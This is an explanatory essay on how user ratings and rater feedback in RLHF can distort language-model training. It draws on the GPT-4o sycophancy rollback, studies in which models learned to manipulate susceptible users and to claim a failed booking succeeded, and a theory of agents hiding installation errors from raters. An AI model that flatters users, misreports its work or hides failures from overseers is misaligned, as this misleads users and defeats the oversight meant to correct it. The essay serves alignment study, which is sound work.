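Training a model on a stock reply can change its behavior well beyond the conversations where that reply is appropriate. Xu and colleagues deliberately added stock replies to the training data to make the 3-billion-parameter model safe without a filter. Where the chatbot had said something unsafe, they replaced its words with a fixed message saying that the subject was sensitive and asking to talk about something else, then trained the model to imitate the result.

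The model became almost perfectly safe, even in the most hostile conversations, but it also gave the stock reply to harmless messages. The share of its replies that the reward model classified as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%, so the reward model must have classified many of the stock replies as bad. It might have learned this from demo users who disliked them, or from low ratings of other replies that did not address what the user had just said.

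Varying the wording and naming the sensitive topic brought the share back to 87.7%. The researchers then added safe conversations in which the stock reply was the wrong answer, and the share returned to 90.4% while the model remained safe. Training on the unsafe replies alone, as examples to avoid, often made the model incoherent, perhaps because it hadn't learned what to write instead.

These results make it more important to know whether Meta kept the demo's own stock replies in the training data. If it did and the reward model scored them as good, the language model was learning to give the filter's stock replies itself. If the reward model scored them as bad, training discouraged the language model from changing the subject, even when that was the best response available.

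### Hostile users and false feedback

Many visitors broke their promise not to provoke the chatbot. Meta called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which for a conversation of average length means at least two of about 23. By this rule, 26% of conversations were adversarial. A 1% threshold would have raised the figure to 47%, so it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Publicity also affected the figure, since a small trial before the launch had attracted far fewer hostile conversations.

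Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from hostile users was genuine. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations. The gap was smaller for disliked messages.

Deliberately false labels could do much more damage. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) simulated "trolls" who gave wrong labels to a classifier's training data. The classifier's error rate was 4% with only honest users and 31% when half of the users were trolls. Identifying every troll and removing their data would lower the rate to 8%, still above 4% because less data would remain.

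Nobody can identify trolls perfectly in practice. For the real feedback, Xu and colleagues trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the rest, and dropped all feedback from any user whose feedback disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. When training the full-size model, they also discarded the good examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages.

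The method assumes that someone who often disagrees with the majority is careless or hostile. But some users could have good reason to disagree often, for example those who consistently object to stock replies that others ignore or like. Removing such users would leave the reward model with less evidence of the filter's mistakes.

### LaMDA: a filter that chooses among the model's own replies

Crowdworkers labeled responses for safety to train the filter for LaMDA, Google's family of chat models with up to 137 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a LaMDA model on these labels to work as a classifier, which screened several candidate responses before the user saw one. *LaMDA* (2022) calls this approach promising for safety.

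LaMDA's filter selects among the model's own replies, whereas BlenderBot 3's replaces some replies with stock ones. A rating of a LaMDA reply is therefore still evidence about the model, though only about the replies that pass the filter. Google had already evaluated an earlier chatbot, Meena, behind a similar filter. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that a classifier removed potentially toxic candidate replies while the researchers collected and evaluated conversations with the full version of Meena.

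Meta also used human labels to improve BlenderBot 3's filter. Retraining the classifier on annotated messages from the demo raised its score for detecting unsafe messages in that data from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old classifier could catch some of these messages, presumably because the data included users' own messages, which the filter could flag but not replace. On one of four standard public datasets, a set of messages written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 86 to 79, although Xu and colleagues write that performance on the four datasets was unaffected.

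If Meta stored only the messages that users saw, these labels could correct the old filter only where it had let an unsafe reply through. Annotators would never have seen the harmless replies that it had wrongly blocked. LaMDA's researchers could avoid this gap by having crowdworkers label candidate replies before any filter removed them.

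## ChatGPT: users rate a finished product

Like visitors to BlenderBot 3, ChatGPT users rate replies from a finished product. To train the first version of ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers rank the model's responses, much as it had for InstructGPT. It did not use ratings from ChatGPT users. By April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI was also training the model with a reward based on users' clicks.

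### Thumbs and side-by-side choices

Users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, or choose between two replies when ChatGPT offers a pair. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI also looks at both kinds of feedback when it tries out a new model on a small number of users.

Complaints on OpenAI's community forum give some idea of what users see when they choose between two replies. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes a screen that begins "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", so at least one of the replies probably came from a model still in testing. In *Stupid Feature*, a user objects to having to choose when both replies are wrong. According to *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, the side-by-side boxes cut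 off the edges of complex answers.

Ibrahim, in *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, describes another case, in which ChatGPT asked whether a second reply was better or worse than a first that had failed to load. If OpenAI saved that vote as an ordinary comparison, the label compares a reply with one the user never saw. These are individual complaints, so they can't show how common such votes are.

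OpenAI may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If someone who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers.

### From the model to the screen

A ChatGPT reply depends on much more than the policy, including the system prompt. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it uses the system message to tell the model when to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's computer, partly because it can update these rules quickly. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to an annoying confirmation request may be rating an instruction that OpenAI changes within a week.

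Memory brings information from earlier conversations into the current one, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. OpenAI lets users control memory in their settings or open a temporary chat, which creates no memories.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, software that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. A thumbs-down might therefore reflect the router's choice of model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trains the router on live use, including how often users switch models and which responses they prefer. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

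ChatGPT can also use tools, and *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists "completing multi-step tasks across tools" among its uses. For web searches, *Transparency & content moderation* describes automated systems that choose which results to present and may leave out sites with illegal or harmful content. ChatGPT may also show products if a question suggests that the user wants to buy something. The reply links to its sources, while a sidebar lists related pages that the reply may not cite. A user who finds the right page in the sidebar might give a thumbs-up to a reply that did not use it.

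Moderation software checks both what users write and what the model generates. In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI says that when it finds such content, it typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, a fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, then a second model classifies the risk posed by the generated response and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI restricts verified security professionals less than other users, so they may see answers that others don't. In September 2026, OpenAI still used both separate classifiers and refusals trained into the model.

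Finally, the interface turns the text into formatting, links and product listings.

OpenAI does test the model separately from the product in some of its safety tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. It estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate the harassment policy, and expected a lower rate in ChatGPT because the test left out the product's other safeguards.

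### What OpenAI stores with a rating

OpenAI's pages on feedback and moderation don't specify whether OpenAI saves a rating of a blocked or altered reply with the raw sample or with what the user saw. Meta's documents on BlenderBot 3 leave the same question open. OpenAI's pages also don't specify whether the company saves the system prompt, memories and search results that the model had at the time. Without them, a reward model could penalize the policy for following an instruction that isn't in the reward model's input.

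Other companies publish more about what they keep. When someone rates a reply from Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation along with any custom styles and model settings, but not the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. Suppose Claude summarizes a contract from Google Drive and the user gives a thumbs-down because the summary omits a deadline. Unless someone has copied the contract into the conversation, Anthropic has the summary and the complaint but not the contract text that would show the omission.

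When someone gives feedback on a logged request in Google's Gemini service for software developers, Google records the request, the model's response, the parameters and other metadata. That person may have written the system prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

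The update combined several changes, among them better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy is the tendency to please users by agreeing with them or praising them.)

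As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 2.0 lower on a reward learned from thumbs. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply's total score is 0.4 higher, but at a weight of 0.6 it is 0.2 lower. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the honest reply by about 55 in the first case and divides them by about 7 in the second. A modest change in weights can therefore reverse the model's behavior even though the honest reply still scores higher on the primary reward.

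OpenAI tested the update in three main ways before launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy.
- In live A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare their behavior with that of other users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its change in tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

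OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The live tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices. If users' taste for agreement had distorted the reward, it would have improved the test results too. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in 2022, when it scored a policy with a second reward model trained on the same kind of ratings.

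By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT over those days could have rated the same policy under two different system prompts.

### What OpenAI established and what it conjectured

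OpenAI's account is reliable on what the company could observe directly, such as the added reward, the test results and the rollback. OpenAI is more tentative about the cause, writing that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

To find the cause, OpenAI could have trained versions of the update that each left out one change and compared their sycophancy, but it published no such comparison. It did test each change separately before combining them, and each looked beneficial. Those tests didn't include a sycophancy evaluation, however, so they might have missed a change that caused the problem by itself.

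In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, but the second post calls the reward based on them an addition. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before April. Neither post explains how OpenAI turned them into a reward.

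In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were less common from the fast model than from the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. That version of GPT-4o did not include the withdrawn April update, so the improvement went beyond undoing it.

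### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested the effect of user feedback alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs of responses. They collected feedback on the latest version of the model, trained it on that feedback and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising.

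The experiments used four situations. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them. Others asked political questions that revealed their opinions, asked whether to try something risky, or asked for help with a booking. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views.

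In the booking task, the booking software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the first experiments, all the users rewarded bad behavior, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic for therapy. They then made only some users susceptible. Even when just 2% were, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

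The model could encourage susceptible users without being penalized by the other 98%, because the best policy can differ for every prompt and these prompts included background about the user. Another language model had written this background to imply that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, so the model only had to recognize those hints. If it had to treat everyone the same, training would suppress encouragement. For example, if encouragement earned +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, it would earn an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96.

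ChatGPT's memory could provide such hints, although the experiment didn't test a memory feature. Real hints would probably be less obvious than the experiment's, and real users' ratings less consistent. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group, but not how often this happens in a real product.

Adding ordinary safety data during training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although in some cases the trained model manipulated users in subtler ways. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

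### Meta's Love Reactions

Meta later trained a model on Love Reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, and measured the result in its own product (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

The researchers chose hearts partly because sending them correlated with continued use. People whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

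The reward model learned from one million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user liked it but didn't react. The researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% because the model would otherwise have seen very few. This multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every reply, so the predicted probabilities are far higher than the real rates, but it shouldn't change which reply scores highest.

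Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Individual clicks are very noisy, but their average over many messages can be highly predictable. However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which differed only in the weight of the heart reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

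| Version | Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. If 0.1% of replies get a heart, a 28% rise means about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. With one million prompts, the moderate version's gain would be only about 100 extra hearts.

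Both versions trained on hearts scored lower than the baseline for helpfulness and safety, and the aggressive version's helpfulness fell further. Both versions also became more cheerful. When the heart reward had too much influence, the model learned to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a fairly direct request for a heart.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left most of it unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.

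This is better evidence about cause than OpenAI's account of its April update, because Meta changed only one weight. It also shows that user feedback can make a model both more popular and less helpful, at least by the standards of Meta's paid annotators. But a heart expresses affection more than a thumbs-up does, and Han and colleagues measured a change in tone, which isn't quite the same as agreeing with users when they are wrong.

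### User reports as test cases

OpenAI also uses feedback to choose what to test. For GPT-5.5, it collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models and measured how often the new model made errors in them. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but it made more claims per reply, so its replies contained an error only 3% less often.

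A mistaken report does little damage here, since the user's click only selects the conversation and doesn't reward or penalize a reply. But the test can't include errors that nobody noticed, and people seem to miss many. OpenAI had a language model with web search check GPT-5's factual claims, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI's researchers looked at the disagreements, they found that the language model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

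## The software installation example: raters see a log and not the work

In some of the earliest RLHF work, raters missed an error because of the camera's position. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by showing people two short video clips at a time and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

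A flat picture gives a poor sense of depth, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distances. Raters also saw little of the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions. Another simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took a person less than an hour to make, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours. A reward learned from a misleading clip would therefore apply to a lot of behavior that nobody watched.

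In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical theory of such errors. They call the problem partial observability, meaning here that the policy has access to the whole situation but the rater sees only part of it. In their main example, an AI agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the raters read only a log of what the commands printed.

### What a rater infers from a silent log

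The agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Once the drivers are installed, it can stop or try to install CUDA. An ordinary installation writes either a success message or an error to the log. If the agent adds `2>/dev/null` to the command, the computer discards any error messages, so the log still shows a success but not a failure.

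The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 for installing CUDA. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points if the error appears in the log and 5 + r if it hid the error, where r is the extra penalty for hiding.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and has no message about CUDA. Either the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent hid the error, for a total of −4 − r. If the rater thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failure, the expected total is

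h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h(5 + r).

With r = 1 and h = 0.5, the rater values this silent log at −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True average | Average according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent that hides errors gets 11 points when CUDA installs and −5 when it doesn't, for an average of 3. When the installation fails, the rater sees a silent log and values it at −2, so the average looks like 4.5 to the rater. Logging errors is actually the best option, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them.

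Hiding pays whenever a silent log looks better than a visible failure, which has a total of −4:

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5/(5 + r).

At r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure still teaches the agent to hide its errors. The threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 20, so milder suspicion is enough to prevent this only if hiding an error is much worse than failing. The chance that CUDA installs doesn't affect the threshold, because hiding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails.

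### The score that RLHF learns

Lang and colleagues assume that a rater values a log at its expected return. This is the average of the true return over every sequence of events that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each sequence is. The rater's choices between logs then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as the scores.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of everything the agent did, so it gives each sequence of events the value of its log, a score that Lang and colleagues call G_obs. Training maximizes the average of G_obs instead of the true return. In the table, this means choosing the highest number in the right-hand column. The same result holds for direct preference optimization.

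If the developers stored every command the agent ran but the rater saw only the log, the extra text would not correct the rater's label. An agent that stopped and one that hid a failure leave the same log, so raters treat them alike, and with enough comparisons the reward model learns to give them the same score. The fuller record would at least let someone find the hidden failures later and relabel them.

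This description idealizes raters, since real people don't calculate expected returns. Lang and colleagues think the problems could be at least as bad in practice.

The raters in the theory misjudge the agent because their beliefs don't change with its policy. If they knew exactly how the agent behaved and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their average score would equal the true return. For example, they would know that an agent which always tries CUDA with errors hidden leaves a silent log only when it fails. They would value that log at −5, and the average score for hiding errors would be 3 again. But raters seldom know a policy this well, and the policy keeps changing during training.

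Raters can't always solve the problem by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that can be applied to software installation. In this version, a careful installation and a careless one leave the same log, except that the careful one occasionally ends in a visible error. If raters prefer the ordinary log, the careless installation scores higher because it never shows an error. If they prefer the log with the error, the agent does best by causing an error on purpose. No pattern of choices between these two logs makes the careful installation the best option.

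### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater overestimates the agent's work when G_obs is above the true return and underestimates it when G_obs is below it. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over everything a policy does, counting cases without that error as zero, and use these averages to define two failures.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when its average overestimation and its average score from raters are both higher than a reference policy's. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The agent that hides CUDA errors is an example. Raters value each of its failures at −2 instead of −5, and half of its attempts fail, so its average overestimation is 1.5, compared with zero for an agent that logs errors.

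*Overjustification* means that raters underestimate a policy less, on average, than they underestimate the reference policy, but its true return is also lower, so the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The CUDA agent can fail in this way too. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a total reward of 1, but the rater would value the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA averages −2.5 if the agent logs errors, and the rater would put the average at −2.9 if it hides them. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can then see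 from the log that it hid nothing.

In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log shows only errors, so a log without errors could mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent skipped it. The agent can also ask for a long, detailed log. A successful installation earns 5 points, or 4 with the long log because raters dislike reading it, and a failed one loses 1. If installation succeeds half the time, installing NumPy with the default log is the best choice, averaging 2 points more than skipping it.

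What the agent learns depends on how confident raters are that a silent log means success. If they are 90% sure, they value silence at 4.5 points, and the agent learns to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. If they are only 10% sure, they value silence at 0.5, and the agent learns to produce the long log, which averages 1.5 points but wastes raters' time proving that the work was done. The agent switches between these strategies when raters are 30% sure, and it doesn't learn to do the ordinary installation in either case.

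### Why the learned policy must show one of them

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF learns a policy that isn't truly optimal, then compared with an optimal policy it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses one equation, which holds for any policy:

average overestimation − average underestimation = average G_obs − average true return.

For the agent that hides CUDA errors, overestimation minus underestimation is 1.5 − 0, which equals the raters' average score minus the true return, 4.5 − 3. The learned policy has a higher average score from raters and a lower true return than a truly optimal policy, so the right side of the equation is larger for it. The left side must be larger too, so the learned policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation is deceptive inflation, because the raters' score is also higher. Less underestimation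 is overjustification, because the true return is also lower.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes that the developers have unlimited comparisons, that training finds the best policy for the learned score, and that the learned policy and the optimal one don't tie on that score.

The analysis leaves out the KL penalty that most RLHF includes, but the penalty may do little to stop the agent from hiding errors. In the table, raters score hiding errors 1 point above logging them. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of hiding errors are e^10, or about 22,000, times the reference model's. The agent would then keep logging errors only if the reference model almost never hid them.

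The two labels are broader than their names suggest. An agent that skips NumPy to please trusting raters also meets the definition of overjustification, even though it does nothing to justify its work. This is because those raters slightly underestimate a quiet success, and an agent that never installs NumPy has no such success to underestimate. The theorem gives no estimate of how much worse the learned policy will be.

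A policy can also hide problems it didn't cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent sometimes starts in a bad situation by chance, then gives up reward to keep the rater from finding out.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is not enough

If developers knew what raters believed about each log, they could build those beliefs into the reward model. They would look for rewards that explain the raters' choices when averaged according to those beliefs. But several sets of rewards may explain the same choices.

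A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can infer only the average reward for the two kinds of success from the raters' choices. Suppose raters think the two kinds are equally likely. Both have a true reward of 10, but rewards of 30 for a success with errors suppressed and −10 for an ordinary one would produce exactly the same choices. If the developers' algorithm settled on 30 and −10, the agent's expected reward would be 13 for hiding errors and −6.5 for logging them, so it would hide them even though the model of the raters was correct.

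Lang and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. A return function fits the raters' choices if and only if it equals

G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, c is a constant, and G′ has an average of zero under the raters' beliefs for every possible log. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for the individual states the agent passes through. They call the set of all such functions G′ the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, G′ adds 20 to one kind of success and subtracts 20 from the other.

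The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only a quiet success and skipping NumPy produce the same log, and the value of skipping follows from other logs that raters can interpret with certainty. Suppose raters value this silent log at 0.5 points more than skipping and think there is a 10% chance that it means success. A quiet success must then be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points more than skipping.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater. They computed the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of event sequences, fitted a reward for each state and calculated the best policy. They did this once on the usual assumption that the rater saw everything and once with the rater's beliefs built in, always with r = 1:

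| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs built in | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skip | Ordinary install | Ordinary install |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Long log | Ordinary install | Ordinary install |

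Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and accounting for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the CUDA task is also ambiguous when the chance of success is 10%. The theory therefore explains only the two NumPy successes.

Real raters would be much harder to model, because their beliefs differ and nobody has a belief about every state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect of the few features they care about. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

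### Letting raters see the tool calls

It may be easier to show raters more of the work than to model what they believe about it. If the CUDA agent's raters saw its commands as well as the log, they would know that no output after a command ending in `2>/dev/null` means a hidden failure. They would value hiding errors at 3 and logging them at 3.5, and RLHF would teach the agent to log errors.

Meta's raters for Llama 3 had this kind of view, since they compared the model's tool calls message by message. A rater could reject the error-hiding command before seeing any result. But the rater would have to know what `2>/dev/null` does, and someone who can judge whether a program works might not.

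Users who rate a finished product usually see less. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which reads web content that users don't see when they rate its answers. Links to sources, or quotations like those Sparrow displayed, let users check some of what the model read. They are less useful for checking actions, such as whether the agent changed a file or made a booking.

In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a real language model learned from feedback to hide a failed booking from simulated users. The model wrote the report that users relied on, whereas the CUDA agent can suppress an error message but can't write a false success message. Lang and colleagues assume that the log depends only on what happened on the computer, and they leave out agents that describe their own results. They describe a hypothetical AI that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them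 that the savings are growing. A rater who reads only the agent's summary is in a similar position.

### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

Even a complete record helps only if raters have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hid nothing from their evaluators but gave them limited time. They compared the outputs of two small models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

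In the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork saw a question, two possible answers, the full passage, and the model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people could read closely in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it and write their own tests.

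The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more often correct:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
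|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

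The raters didn't seem to be trying less hard. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). However, the programming result comes from only ten people, and the increase in their error rates barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also examined why people missed the errors. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included made-up statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests a student wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own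 tests, while the pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

The programming reward partly explains this. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63). But it also directly trained the model to write programs that passed simple tests, whether or not they were correct, so no reward model had to learn that shortcut from human ratings.

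### What the reading model could not read

The reading experiment had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and concluded that bugs may explain much of the result. Evaluators had the whole passage, but the policy usually received only a short piece of it during training, and the reward model received none.

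The code cut the policy's input to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86–88% of cases they did not. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

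This differs from Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the policy has full information and the rater sees only part of it. Here the policy often had no way to find the right answer, so it could raise its reward only by producing more persuasive arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, giving the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing.

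The passages may not explain the whole difference. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the policy needed the full text to learn to answer correctly. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. This conflicts with a statement in their summary that the missing text entirely explains why the policy exploited the reward model. The newer model or the added reasoning must have contributed too, and they didn't have the computing budget to test those changes separately.

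Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluation in practice is limited in the same way. But their paper doesn't mention that the policy and reward model lacked the passage, and it presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the model the text it was supposed to read.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original measurements still show that people with three minutes and the full passage approved many wrong answers from these models, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect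 is when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have rewarded dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this training, so the effect of the limit is unknown.

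## Reasoning models: graders see the answer and not the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a long internal text in which the model tries different strategies and recognizes its mistakes. Users may see only an automatic summary of it, and some developers deliberately hide it from the grader during training.

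Most of these graders are language models that read and score a transcript, or programs that run tests on the model's code. Human judgments can still affect the score through preference models, which are reward models trained on human comparisons. Whether the grader is a person or a program, the reward depends on only part of what the model wrote, but training on that reward can also change how it writes the rest.

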